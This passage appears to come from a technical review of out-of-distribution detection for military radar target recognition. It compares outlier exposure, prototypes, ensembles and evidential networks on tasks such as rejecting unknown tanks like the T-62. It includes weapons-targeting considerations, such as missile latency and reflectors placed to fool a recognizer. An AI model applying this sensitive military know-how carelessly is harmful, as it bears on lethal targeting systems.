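In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Learning from the Deployment Environment*, Inkawhich, Zhang and colleagues (2022) look for better stand-ins in the area where the system operates. They first train the recognizer offline to identify known targets accurately and reject unknown ones. During deployment, the system collects a small library of images from its surroundings, and the recognizer trains on them briefly. These images come from the right sensor and terrain, and may even show the unknown types it needs to reject. In tests on satellite scenes and radar targets, tens or hundreds of images were enough to drastically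 improve detection of difficult unknowns.

The images arrive without labels, so some may show known targets. Suppose that an engineer puts them all into the auxiliary term of the outlier exposure loss, and that a share π of them show known types. The first term then pushes the network to label a T-72 correctly, while the second pushes it to give a T-72 equal probabilities. If these known vehicles look like the training images and the types occur in the same proportions, the loss is lowest when the correct type has a probability of:

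p_y = (1 + λπ/C) / (1 + λπ)

For three types, λ = 0.5 and a pool in which 30% of images show known types, this comes to 91%. The probability for unknowns that look different from all known types still drops to 33%, so a threshold can separate them from known types. The damage is greater when one type dominates the known vehicles in the pool. If they are all T-72s, and the three types are equally common in training, the probability for a T-72 falls to 79%.

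The worst case is a pool of images showing T-72s with new armor or from an angle missing from the training set. No labeled image then counteracts the second term of the loss, and their probability can fall to 33%. The recognizer would learn to reject known targets in the conditions where it has to work. These figures assume that training reaches the lowest possible loss, which a brief update may not do.

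Inkawhich and colleagues found that the rules for adding and removing library images were critical, as was the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The thesis describes separate libraries for known and unknown targets, so the system has to sort the images it collects. If it sorts them by its own scores, it may put a T-62 that it confidently labels as a T-72 in the wrong library, and the update would reinforce the error. The update also would not directly help the system with target types that first appear after the collection.

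*Distribution Shifts at Scale*, a study of satellite images, describes a way to sort data of unknown origin automatically, by comparing them with known data in feature space and assigning provisional labels. The method would probably have the same trouble with a T-62, because it would mislabel unknowns whose features overlap with those of known types.

### Generated unknowns and an extra class

Another approach generates artificial unknowns and gives the recognizer an extra output for them. A recognizer for ten types has eleven outputs and rejects an image when "unknown" has the highest probability. *Threshold-free Adaptive Open-set Classifier for SAR Target Recognition* describes a version for radar that uses a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one network produces images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. The method also pushes apart generated images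 with the same label, so that the artificial unknowns vary more.

This removes the need to set a threshold, but the generated images determine where rejection begins. If they lie far from the known types, the recognizer will accept too many unknown targets. If they overlap with the known types, it will reject real targets of those types. Hendrycks and colleagues found that networks with a reject class, even with outlier exposure, detected unknowns less well than networks trained to give equal probabilities.

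A simpler way to generate unknowns is to mix the features of two known types. Researchers tried this on MSTAR with the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun as the unknown and the other nine vehicles as known types. A standard network mislabeled every ZSU-23-4 image but was correct on 87.5% of all test images. With an extra class and mixed features, the network rejected 45% of the ZSU-23-4 images, but its overall accuracy fell to 86.5%.

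Also training the network to cluster each known type more tightly raised rejection of the ZSU-23-4 to 77%, but overall accuracy rose only to 87.7%. The ZSU-23-4 supplies 274 of the 2,425 images in the usual test set. At those proportions, the results imply that accuracy on the nine known types fell from about 99% to 89%. Adding a second network, trained alongside the first on known types only and sharing its weights, raised overall accuracy to 90.3%. That is less than three percentage points above a network that could not reject anything, and the experiment tested only one unknown type.

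*A Comprehensive Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also creates stand-ins from radar features, placing random points near the boundaries between known types. This trains the recognizer to reject ambiguous vehicles, such as one whose features are halfway between those of a T-72 and a BMP-2. But the features of an unknown type such as the T-62 may fall inside the T-72 cluster or on its far side, where there are no generated points.

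Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) object more broadly in *Known Meets Unknown* that generative methods depend on complicated training and on assumptions about the unknowns, and that their samples may not represent real unknowns. Hendrycks and colleagues compared generated and real stand-ins directly. For the ten-class photograph task, training with GAN images raised the AUROC only from 88.1% to 89.6%, while fine-tuning on varied real photographs raised it to 97.2%.

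Simulating radar physics can make the generated examples more realistic. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, describe simulators that trace radar rays bouncing off 3D models. These can create radar images of a tank that nobody has measured. However, they note that simulated images don't match measured ones perfectly. If all the images of known vehicles were measured and all the stand-ins were simulated, a network could learn to tell simulated images from measured ones and still accept a real T-62 as a known vehicle.

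*Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification* (2026) generates radar signatures of drones from continuous physical parameters. Earlier GAN methods put all unknowns into one reject class, but with this method, mechanically different unknown drones form separate clusters without retraining. That would help an operator see that two rejected drones are of different types. A drone whose signature depends on something outside the chosen parameters could still be missed.

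### Prototypes and empty space

Prototype methods need no images of unknowns, real or artificial. A prototype is a point in feature space that represents one known type, and training moves the features of each image toward the prototype of its type:

prototype loss = average over known images of ‖h − m_y‖²

Here h is the image's features and m_y is the prototype of its type. With this loss alone, all the prototypes could move to the same place, so engineers combine it with the ordinary classification loss or a penalty for prototypes that are too close together. This should produce tight clusters with empty space between them. The recognizer assigns each image to the nearest prototype, or rejects the image if that prototype is too far away.

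Researchers compared several such methods on MSTAR. They trained each on the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72, and used the other seven vehicles, including the T-62, as unknowns.

| Method | Known types classified correctly | Unknown types rejected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 74.9% | 79.3% |
| Reciprocal points | 68.2% | 73.3% |
| Learned prototypes | 86.7% | 85.4% |
| Fixed class centers | 81.1% | 96.3% |
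| Separated prototypes, one threshold per type | 94.4% | 94.2% |

A reciprocal point, the reverse of a prototype, represents everything outside a type, and training pushes the type away from it. The version in the table also generated artificial unknowns but still came last. Xiao and colleagues faulted earlier radar methods for ignoring the intrinsic characteristics of SAR targets, and combined reciprocal points with information about how radar waves scatter.

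The best result in the table depends on which vehicles are known. When the same researchers picked four known types at random and used the other six as unknowns, the winning method's overall accuracy was 81.6%, compared with 94.2% for the original three known types. Rejection may also depend partly on the ground where each vehicle was parked. Shaya cites an experiment in which removing the ground clutter from MSTAR images cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%, while masking the target cut it to 27%.

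Zhao and colleagues point out that methods based on distance from a prototype can't reliably reject unknown targets whose features fall within or near a dense cluster of known ones. Tight clusters could make this worse, because the network learns to group all T-72s together by ignoring differences among them, and some of the ignored details might have identified a T-62.

In *SpHOR*, Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2025) call this problem the familiarity trap, in which a network confuses a new category with a similar known one because it relies on features that several classes share. To address it, they scale all feature vectors to the same length and push the classes toward perpendicular directions, which encourages features specific to one class. They also blend pairs of training images and their labels. For instance, a blend of 60% T-72 and 40% BMP-2 would be labeled in those proportions.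 The blends serve as ambiguous stand-ins for unknown targets, and the network learns to keep them away from the class centers.

On a benchmark of closely related categories, such as types of aircraft, AUROC rose by up to 5.2 points. This suggests that better features help with near unknowns, though Bahavan and colleagues did not test radar images. A blend of two vehicles also doesn't look like a third vehicle, so blends alone give little protection against a T-62.

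### Known types as stand-ins for each other

Safaei and colleagues use the known types themselves as stand-ins. Alongside an ordinary classifier, their network has a binary classifier for each type, which estimates the probability qᵢ that an image shows type i. For an image of type y, the binary classifiers train on this loss:

loss = −log q_y + max over i ≠ y of [−log(1 − qᵢ)]

The first part raises the probability for the correct type. The second lowers only the highest probability among the wrong types. If a T-72 gets 0.9 from the T-72 classifier, 0.4 from the BMP-2 classifier and 0.1 from the BTR-70 classifier, training corrects the BMP-2 classifier but not the BTR-70 one. Without this selection, each binary classifier would train on far more negative examples than positive ones and become biased toward "no".

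In use, the ordinary classifier picks a type, and the matching binary classifier estimates the probability that the image belongs to that type. Safaei and colleagues reject the image if this probability is below 0.9.

The tests used visible and thermal images of eight vehicle types, including the T-72, BMP-2 and a pickup truck. Each trial treated five randomly chosen types as known and the other three as unknown. With images from all tested ranges combined, the method's AUROC was 94.9% for visible images and 92.9% for thermal images. Using only the highest softmax percentage gave 94.7% and 92.0%. The improvement was smaller than the variation between runs.

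The gain was larger when the system had to give one of the five labels or answer "unknown". Accuracy was about 86% for both kinds of image, compared with 81% to 82% for OpenMax. Since AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, part of this gain may come from a better threshold rather than a better ranking. Distance mattered more than the choice of method, with the thermal AUROC falling from 96.3% at 1,000 meters to 87.5% at 3,000 meters.

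*An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR* (2023) also uses known types as stand-ins, but rotates them. Six MSTAR types are known and four are unknown. Each round of training uses four of the six known types for classification and treats the other two as unknown. There are 15 possible pairs of stand-ins, so the network is trained to reject many combinations and can't memorize one set of unknowns.

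Both methods avoid the cost of collecting outside data, but their stand-ins cover only the variety in the target list. A T-72 classifier trained with only the BMP-2 and BTR-70 as negative examples can accept anything with a tank's turret and gun. Adding an M60 to the list would make it learn what distinguishes one tank from another.

### How closely stand-ins must resemble the unknowns

All of these methods assume that a system trained to reject the stand-ins, or the space between known types, will also reject real unknowns. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) states this assumption formally for outlier exposure. Training reduces the error on auxiliary data, but performance in use depends on the error on real unknown data, which can be different.

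Stand-ins for far unknowns don't have to resemble them closely. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier using ordinary photographs as stand-ins, and it became better at rejecting emojis.

Variety among the stand-ins matters more than their number. In the ten-class photograph task, stand-ins from 30 categories worked better than those from ten, but going from 30 to 50 added almost nothing. Using known photographs with added noise as stand-ins didn't help at all, because the network quickly memorized the noise pattern.

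Unrelated stand-ins work less well for specialized images. *RODEO* (2025) compared noise, photographs from ImageNet and outliers adapted to each dataset. The table gives the AUROC for five kinds of known data.

| Known data | Noise | ImageNet photographs | Adapted outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 64.4% | 87.3% | 87.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 60.1% | 90.0% | 99.4% |
| Head CT scans | 59.0% | 61.8% | 87.3% |
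| Brain MRI scans | 45.3% | 69.3% | 76.3% |
| Industrial products | 41.9% | 64.6% | 61.5% |

Adapting the outliers made no difference for small photographs, which already resemble ImageNet. It raised the AUROC by more than 25 points for head CT scans, but lowered it slightly for industrial products. SAR images have little in common with everyday photographs, so the results for medical scans are probably the better guide to how adapting the outliers would affect them.

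Training a recognizer to detect near unknowns such as the T-62 requires stand-ins that resemble the known types, but using only these can weaken detection of less similar inputs. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to difficult outliers, detection of the hardest unknowns improved but detection of noise became slightly worse. An auxiliary set for a tank recognizer would therefore need other tanks as well as trucks, empty ground and sensor noise, preferably all from the same radar so that the network can't separate them by image quality.

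## Uncertainty estimates from ensembles, Bayesian and evidential networks

Stand-ins help only as much as they resemble the real unknowns, but another group of methods doesn't need them. These methods estimate how much a recognizer's answer depends on gaps in its training, usually by checking whether slightly different versions of the recognizer give the same answer. If the versions disagree, the image is probably unlike the training images, and the system can reject it.

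### Ambiguous images and missing knowledge

A recognizer's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons, which *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) defines. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from inherently random effects or missing information in the data, and more training can't reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data could supply.

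If a building hides half of a vehicle and the visible half fits the BMP-2 and the BTR-70 equally well, more training images of each would not settle which vehicle it is, so this uncertainty is aleatoric. A T-72 seen from an angle missing from the training set causes epistemic uncertainty, which training images from that angle would remove.

A sharp image of a T-62 is also a case of missing knowledge, because an analyst who knew the tank could name it from the same image. An unknown type should therefore raise epistemic uncertainty, but there is no reason for it to raise aleatoric uncertainty. The highest softmax percentage mixes the two, although they require different responses. A second image from another angle would let the network identify the half-hidden BMP-2 but not the T-62.

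### Ensembles, dropout and Bayesian networks

A deep ensemble is a set of networks of the same design, each trained from different random starting weights. Every network classifies each new image, and the system averages the probabilities they assign to each class. Training pushes the networks to agree only on images like those in the training set.

Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from one network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, and engineers normally disable it after training. For Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on and run the network T times on the same image, with different units switched off each time.

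A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Training starts from a broad distribution, the prior, and updates it with the data. Exact updating is impractical for large networks, so engineers fit a simpler distribution, draw several sets of weights from it and classify an image with each set.

All three methods produce several softmax outputs for one image. The usual way to extract the epistemic part is mutual information:

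mutual information = H(average output) − average of H(each output)

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

H is the entropy, which is zero when one type has 100% of the probability and highest when all types are equally probable. The first term is the total uncertainty and the second is the aleatoric part. The table applies the formula to five networks and three vehicle types. Where a network gives one type 98%, the other two types get 1% each.

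| Outputs of the five networks | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two give the T-72 98%, two give the BMP-2 98%, one gives the BTR-70 98% | 1.06 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| All five give about 40%, 40% and 20% | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0 |
| All five give the T-72 98% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same average output, so the average can't distinguish them. An unknown type should cause the confident disagreement in the first row, while the shared doubt in the second fits the half-hidden vehicle. *X-Fake* (2024), which applies Monte Carlo dropout to SAR images, splits uncertainty the same way but uses variances instead of entropies. Its epistemic part, summed over the types, would be 0.60 for the first row and zero for the other two.

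The target in the third row could be a T-72, but it could also be a T-62. All five networks may have missed the difference because they learned from the same images and labels, so Li and colleagues' criticism applies to ensembles too.

The more the networks in an ensemble differ, the less likely they are to make the same mistakes. According to *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025), Fort and colleagues argued that ensembles generally outperform Monte Carlo dropout because their members are less correlated. Yang and Yee (2023) list further objections to dropout in *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task*. One, from Osband, is that dropout estimates risk (the randomness of the outcomes) rather than uncertainty about the model. The engineer chooses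 the share of units to drop, so the spread between runs need not shrink as the training set grows.

### A radar test with altered vehicles

Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, used mutual information to detect tampering with the ten MSTAR vehicles. Two of the four authors work at the US Army Research Laboratory. The team trained three Bayesian neural networks and altered the test images to simulate one, two or three small reflectors on each vehicle, placed to fool the recognizer. Three reflectors cut one network's accuracy from 97.3% to 8.0%.

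The system detected 66% to 86% of the altered images, depending on the network and the number of reflectors, with the threshold set to flag at most 10% of unaltered ones. Allowing 20% false alarms raised this to 81% to 92%. The system also highlighted the pixels that most influenced the label, and these covered 69% to 94% of the reflectors.

If 10 of 1,000 vehicles carried reflectors, the 10% setting would detect seven to nine of them and raise about 99 false alarms, which an operator would have to check.

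The experiment also didn't include any unknown target types. A T-72 with reflectors is still a T-72, so ideally the system would label it correctly. Ye and colleagues chose the threshold using a validation set in which half the images were altered, but an engineer preparing for an unknown tank has no images of it. The reflectors were placed only to change the label. An attacker who also placed them to keep the sampled networks in agreement might avoid detection.

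Bayesian networks can also be confidently wrong about unfamiliar radar images. In a study of SAR target detection, researchers collected out-of-distribution images that a Bayesian network had misclassified with high certainty and added them to the training data, a fix that requires identifying the errors first. Recall, the share of targets found, improved by 11.8% over the baseline method, and the false positive rate fell by 7.08%.

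### Evidential deep learning

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, proposed a way to estimate uncertainty with one network and one pass. They replace softmax with a function that has no negative outputs, such as one that sets every negative number to zero. The output for type k is its evidence, eₖ, and the rest is arithmetic:

αₖ = eₖ + 1

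S = α₁ + … + α_K

probability of type k = αₖ / S

uncertainty = K / S

K is the number of known types. The αₖ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which gives the plausibility of each way to divide 100% probability among the types. If every αₖ is 1, all divisions are equally plausible. Evidence for the T-72 makes divisions that favor it more plausible.

With three types and no evidence, S is 3 and the uncertainty is 3/3, or 1. Evidence of (27, 0, 0) gives parameters of (28, 1, 1), so S is 30 and the uncertainty is 3/30, or 0.1. The table adds two cases to match the four combinations in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024).

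| Evidence | Probabilities | Uncertainty | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| (27, 0, 0) | 93%, 3%, 3% | 0.1 | One type dominates, much evidence |
| (3, 0, 0) | 67%, 17%, 17% | 0.5 | One type dominates, little evidence |
| (9, 9, 9) | 33% each | 0.1 | Ambiguous, much evidence |
| (0, 0, 0) | 33% each | 1 | No evidence |

Ideally, a half-hidden BMP-2 would produce something like the third row and a T-62 would produce something like the fourth, although the softmax percentages would be the same for both.

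The framework comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, which can assign belief to a group of possibilities as well as to a single one. The uncertainty K/S is the belief assigned to the whole list of known types. Strictly, it means "any of the three", not "none of the three". The theory cannot assign belief to a fourth type, so rejecting a target of that type depends on the network producing little evidence for the three known ones.

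*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) uses this feature of the theory more directly. Its method combines the outputs of several ordinary classifiers and can assign belief to a group of similar aircraft, so the answer can be "bomber or civilian airliner" until more data arrive. This helps with ambiguity among known types, but an unknown aircraft would still be labeled as a known type or a group of known types.

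The evidential network learns from this loss, where yₖ is 1 for the correct type and 0 for the others, and pₖ is the probability above:

loss = Σ (yₖ − pₖ)² + Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (S + 1)

Evidence of (27, 0, 0), all for the T-72, has a loss of 0.01 if the image shows a T-72 and 1.81 if it shows a BMP-2. Producing no evidence has a loss of 0.83 either way. A network that can't tell which vehicle an image shows therefore does better by producing no evidence. Sensoy and colleagues add a penalty for evidence that favors wrong types, and phase it in over the first ten passes through the data. However, all the training images show known types, so the loss doesn't directly control how much evidence the network produces for an image of a T-62.

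Sensoy and colleagues tested networks trained on handwritten digits with images of letters, and networks trained on five classes of small photographs with five other classes. On the unknown classes, the evidential network's outputs had higher entropy than those of an ensemble, a dropout network and several other Bayesian networks. Its accuracy on the five known photo classes was 83%, compared with 79% for the ensemble and 84% for dropout. To treat all methods alike, the researchers compared entropies instead of K/S, so these results don't show that K/S is the better measure.

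When an image of the digit 1 was rotated, an ordinary network labeled it a 2 at 60° to 100° and a 5 at 110° to 130°, with high probability. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply at about 50°. The digit was still a 1, so the network was reacting to an unfamiliar orientation rather than an unfamiliar class. The same reaction could make a recognizer reject a T-72 seen from an unfamiliar angle.

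Military laboratories have supported the method from the start. Kaplan works at the US Army Research Laboratory, which sponsored the 2018 research with the UK Ministry of Defence. The laboratory also funded *Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), a study of evidential classification. In radar research, *Cross-Resolution SAR Target Detection Using Structural Hierarchy Adaptation and Reliable Adjacency Alignment* (2025) uses evidential uncertainty to adapt a detector to images of a different resolution. Other radar researchers use these uncertainty estimates to decide which simulated images or provisional labels to trust during training. These radar uses rank known data by reliability rather than reject unknown types.

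### What the evidential number measures

Bengs and colleagues object that a network cannot learn from data how uncertain it should be. If 60% of similar images show a T-72, the correct probability for the T-72 is 60%, and a good loss rewards a network for predicting it. There is no correct value for the network's confidence in that 60%, because a label shows only which vehicle was in the image.

They also show that when a network minimizes its average loss over all the probabilities it considers possible, the usual losses lead it to put all its weight on the single best estimate. If a coin lands heads in 60% of the training tosses, the network minimizes its loss by reporting unlimited evidence for a 60% chance of heads, whether the data contain ten tosses or ten thousand.

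Engineers prevent this with a penalty that pulls the evidence toward zero. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what a network then learns. For a widely used group of losses, the best possible solution for data like the training data is:

αₖ = 1 + pₖ / λ, so that K / S = K / (K + 1/λ)

Here pₖ is the true probability of type k and λ is the weight of the penalty. For three types, the uncertainty is 0.23 if λ is 0.1 and 0.03 if λ is 0.01. It does not depend on how ambiguous the image is or how many training images were used. On photographs, Shen and colleagues found that measured epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant as the training set grew, even though accuracy improved. The aleatoric estimate changed with λ, when it should have depended only on the data.

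The formula doesn't fit the 2018 loss exactly, because that loss penalizes only evidence for wrong types. For easy training images, the loss keeps falling as evidence for the correct type grows, so their uncertainty depends partly on how long training lasts and is no better as a measure of what the network has learned.

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) propose a standard for comparison. Training an ordinary network on each of many training sets of the same size would produce a spread of predictions, which would show how much they depend on the particular data. In a simulation with two classes, the researchers retrained a network 100 times and compared this spread with the evidential estimate. The two differed substantially, especially where there were no training data, which is where one would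 hope an unknown target falls. The researchers describe the penalty as an uncertainty budget, whose size the engineer sets through λ.

The critics agree on the conclusion, but Shen and colleagues point out an error in Bengs and colleagues' proof, which treats the entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point as zero when it is minus infinity.

Evidential networks may still detect unknown inputs, since detection needs only a ranking, as Jürgens and colleagues note. But the criticism rules out a universal cutoff such as 0.5 and comparisons between the uncertainty values of two recognizers. An operator who reads "uncertainty 0.1" learns little without knowing how the engineer chose λ.

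Shen and colleagues argue that evidential networks are energy-based detectors. If αₖ is the exponential of the logit zₖ, as in several versions of the method, the logarithm of S equals the negative energy score. K/S then ranks images in the same order as energy, though a network trained on the evidential loss may produce different logits. In their tests on small photographs, a smaller λ always improved detection. This makes sense if K/S is a detection score that benefits from a large gap, but not if it measures knowledge. If their argument is right, evidential networks would have the same difficulty with a T-62 as the energy score.

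### Replies and repairs

Defenders of the method have mostly narrowed their claims. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) interpret the evidence as counts of imaginary observations that update a prior, and show that the method fits a generalized form of Bayesian statistics. When S is large, K/S is roughly proportional to a recognized measure, the mutual information of the Dirichlet distribution, which is about (K − 1)/(2S). They accept that K/S never falls to zero, however large the training set. They also treat the total added to the evidence as adjustable. For evidence of (27, 0, 0), adding a total of 2 instead of 3, as one earlier proposal recommends, lowers the uncertainty from 0.10 to 0.07.

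*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential learning to clicks on search results, accepts the theoretical criticism of the method but defends it as a useful heuristic. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) addresses a separate problem: a network learns almost nothing from a training image if its output function gives that image zero evidence for every type. Fixing this improves training but does not change what the uncertainty means.

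Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, address the criticism directly. They replace the constant 1/λ with an estimate of how many training images lie near the input:

αₖ = 1 + n · d(x) · pₖ(x)

Here n is the number of training images, d(x) is their estimated density around input x, and pₖ(x) is an ordinary classifier's probability for type k. Uncertainty now falls as data accumulate, but it approaches 1 in regions with no training images. An engineer can use any classifier and train the density estimate separately.

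The density estimate is the weak point. Shen and colleagues found no clear advantage for earlier density-based versions and reported that they can fail even with a moderate number of dimensions. A radar network may have 256 features. If the engineer estimates density in those features and a T-62 falls inside the T-72 cluster, the estimate will be high, and the system will count T-72 images as evidence when it classifies the T-62.

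Shen and colleagues instead train an ensemble of networks, each on a random subset of the training data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of the ensemble's predictions. This network's uncertainty does shrink with more data. Across four sets of unfamiliar images, it and an earlier network that imitates an ensemble detected more of the images than standard evidential networks did, especially when there were 100 known classes. However, one of the four sets consisted of corrupted photographs of known classes, which a target recognizer should often label rather than reject.

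### The cost on a drone or missile

An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times the memory and computation of one. Monte Carlo dropout stores a single network but must run it many times. *The Benefit of the Doubt* (2021), a study of small devices that process their own sensor data, compared ensembles of 3, 5 and 10 networks with 3 to 30 dropout passes. Evidential networks need only one pass, as does the network that Shen and colleagues train to imitate several others, because the extra work happens before deployment.

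Memory is unlikely to be the obstacle for radar image chips. The smallest network in the experiment by Ye and colleagues has fewer than 400,000 weights, judging by its layer sizes, so ten copies would take up less than 20 megabytes. Time may matter more. Suppose one pass over one object takes 5 milliseconds and the detector finds 40 candidate objects. A single network needs 0.2 seconds to process them all, during which a missile flying at 250 meters per second covers 50 meters. Ten passes per object, run in sequence, take 2 seconds, and the missile covers 500 meters. A slow drone circling an area could tolerate the delay, though the extra computation would use battery power.

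Running the networks in parallel would shorten the delay, but the hardware would add weight and use more power. BatchEnsemble, one of the methods tested in *Benchmarking Probabilistic Deep Learning Methods for License Plate Recognition* (2023), saves memory by building each member's weights from a large matrix that all members share and a small one of its own. An engineer could also run the full ensemble only on objects that a first network classifies with low confidence. That would save most of the computation, but if the first network labeled a T-62 as a T-72 with high confidence, the ensemble would never check it.

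## Telling a new target from a known target in new conditions

The methods described so far reject images that differ from the training images. A recognizer trained on T-72s but not T-62s should reject a T-62 but still label a T-72 when the radar views it from a new angle or its crew has added armor. Both cases produce images that differ from the training images, and detectors often confuse them in tests on radar images.

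### Unfamiliar images with correct labels

Rainey and colleagues, who work mainly at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, tested whether the images a recognizer gets wrong are also the unfamiliar ones. They trained 50 copies of one network design on simulated radar images of the ten SAMPLE vehicles, each starting from different random weights. They added heavy random noise to the images during training. Accuracy on real images taken at about 17° reached 92% with the noise, compared with at most 26% without it.

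They set a nearest-neighbor detector to flag 1% of simulated images with the same noise, then ran it on six test sets. The table gives the range of results for four networks, from the least to the most accurate.

| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Labeled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
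| Real, two types at 30° | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | no correct label |
| Pure noise | 100% | no correct label |

The detector flagged far more of the clean simulated images than of the real ones, although the networks labeled the clean images more accurately. Of the 1,345 clean images, 806 were noise-free versions of the training images.

The share of images flagged was also a poor guide to which networks were more accurate. Among the four networks, the one with the most flagged images at 30° was also the most accurate on them. Across all 50 networks, accuracy at 30° ranged from 11% to 96% and had almost no correlation (0.02) with the share of images that passed the detector. The only statistically significant correlation, 0.36, was for real images at similar angles, and it accounts for about 13% of the variation in accuracy.

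Rainey and colleagues looked for a geometric property of the features that would predict accuracy and have not found one. This is probably partly because distance counts every change in the features, including those that don't affect the label. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes the same mismatch in the highest softmax percentage, which for small changes responds to only one direction in feature space. In a network with 768 features, an image's features can change along any of the other 767 directions with almost no effect on the percentage. A clean image of a T-72 may therefore lie far from all the noisy ones and still be well inside the region the network labels T-72.

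Rainey and colleagues conclude that this kind of detection can't replace a measure of performance. That holds for comparing test sets or networks, but the flag was somewhat informative for individual real images. The four networks labeled 52% to 78% of the flagged images correctly, compared with 76% to 92% of the others. The most accurate of the four made 172 errors on the 1,345 real images. Rejecting every flagged image would have prevented about 96 of these errors, but it would also have discarded 336 correct labels.

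### One threshold, two errors

The test by Rainey and colleagues had no unknown vehicles. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, by Nathan Inkawhich of the Air Force Research Laboratory, reports a test with both unknown vehicles and a new viewing angle. "Few-shot" means that the recognizer learns each type from only a few labeled images.

Inkawhich first trained a network without labels on about 100,000 radar chips. Around 90% of them show ships, and none show MSTAR vehicles. A small classifier then learned seven MSTAR types from 1 to 25 labeled images each, and the other three types served as unknowns. Outlier exposure used the same chips as auxiliary images, so it needed no extra data. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over 250 random runs.

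| Unknown inputs | 5 images per type, basic | 5 images, outlier exposure | 25 images per type, basic | 25 images, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out MSTAR vehicles | 64.1% | 67.2% | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| Simulated vehicles on roads | 56.3% | 95.9% | 68.3% | 97.3% |
| Simulated vehicles on grass | 40.3% | 87.0% | 52.5% | 87.2% |
| Noise | 27.0% | 99.5% | 21.3% | 99.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 15.5% | 95.8% | 22.2% | 95.8% |

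An AUROC of 21.3% is much worse than guessing and means that a noise image scored as more familiar than a real known vehicle almost four times out of five. Outlier exposure corrected this, but it added only two or three points for the held-out vehicles, which are the closest equivalent here to a T-62. Adding labeled images helped much more with the held-out vehicles. The high figures for simulated vehicles may also be partly due to the simulation, since these images differ from the known ones in source as well as in vehicle type.

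Inkawhich then tested the recognizer, which had been trained at 17°, on known vehicles at 30°. Their scores dropped into the same range as those of the held-out vehicles, so a threshold that rejects most held-out vehicles would also reject most known vehicles at 30°. Inkawhich concludes that this design cannot perform well on all three groups at once.

The study shows the overlap only as curves, but invented numbers make the choice clearer. Suppose each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered at 3 for known vehicles at the usual angle, 1 for known vehicles at the new angle and 0.5 for unknown vehicles.

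| Threshold | Known, usual angle, accepted | Known, new angle, accepted | Unknown, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.16 | 80% | 12% | 5% |
| 0.16 | 99.8% | 80% | 63% |

An engineer who checks the system only at the usual angle will choose a threshold of about 2.16 and see no problem. At the new angle, the same threshold rejects seven of every eight known vehicles, many of which the system would have labeled correctly. With four known types and 25 images of each, Inkawhich's recognizer still labeled 81% of images at 30° correctly after outlier exposure.

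Li and colleagues see a deeper conflict, because engineers design networks and their training to keep the output the same when conditions change, which makes the output a poor indicator of such a change. They also report that outlier exposure often makes networks less accurate in new conditions. The loss was small in Inkawhich's study, where four-type accuracy at 30° was 81.0% with outlier exposure and 82.0% without it. But accuracy measures only whether the labels are correct, and a recognizer could label a T-72 at 30° correctly while lowering its score enough to reject it.

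### Tanks with new equipment

Changing a target's equipment can alter its radar image as much as changing the viewing angle. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists a target's configuration, its material and the position of its moving parts among the factors that affect how it reflects radar. Such changes make images of one target type more varied and can make different types harder to tell apart.

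MSTAR allows a limited test because it contains three BMP-2s and three T-72s, identified by serial number. Wang and colleagues trained on one vehicle of each type and tested on the other two. Their ordinary network labeled 91.0% of images of the unseen vehicles correctly, about the same as the 91.6% for the rest of the test set. Adding a training loss that makes the network represent images of the same type more similarly, and images of different types less similarly, raised these figures to 97.2% and 98.5%. The comparison isn't exact because the rest of the test set included eight other types, some harder to recognize.

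The same loss also improved rejection. Wang and colleagues trained on the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72, and used a howitzer and a truck as unknowns. At a threshold that accepted 90% of the known vehicles, the ordinary network also accepted 56.1% of the unknown ones, while the improved network accepted 20.5%. Better features can therefore improve both tolerance of new variants and rejection of new types. The trade-off Inkawhich found applies when the features are fixed and only the threshold can change.

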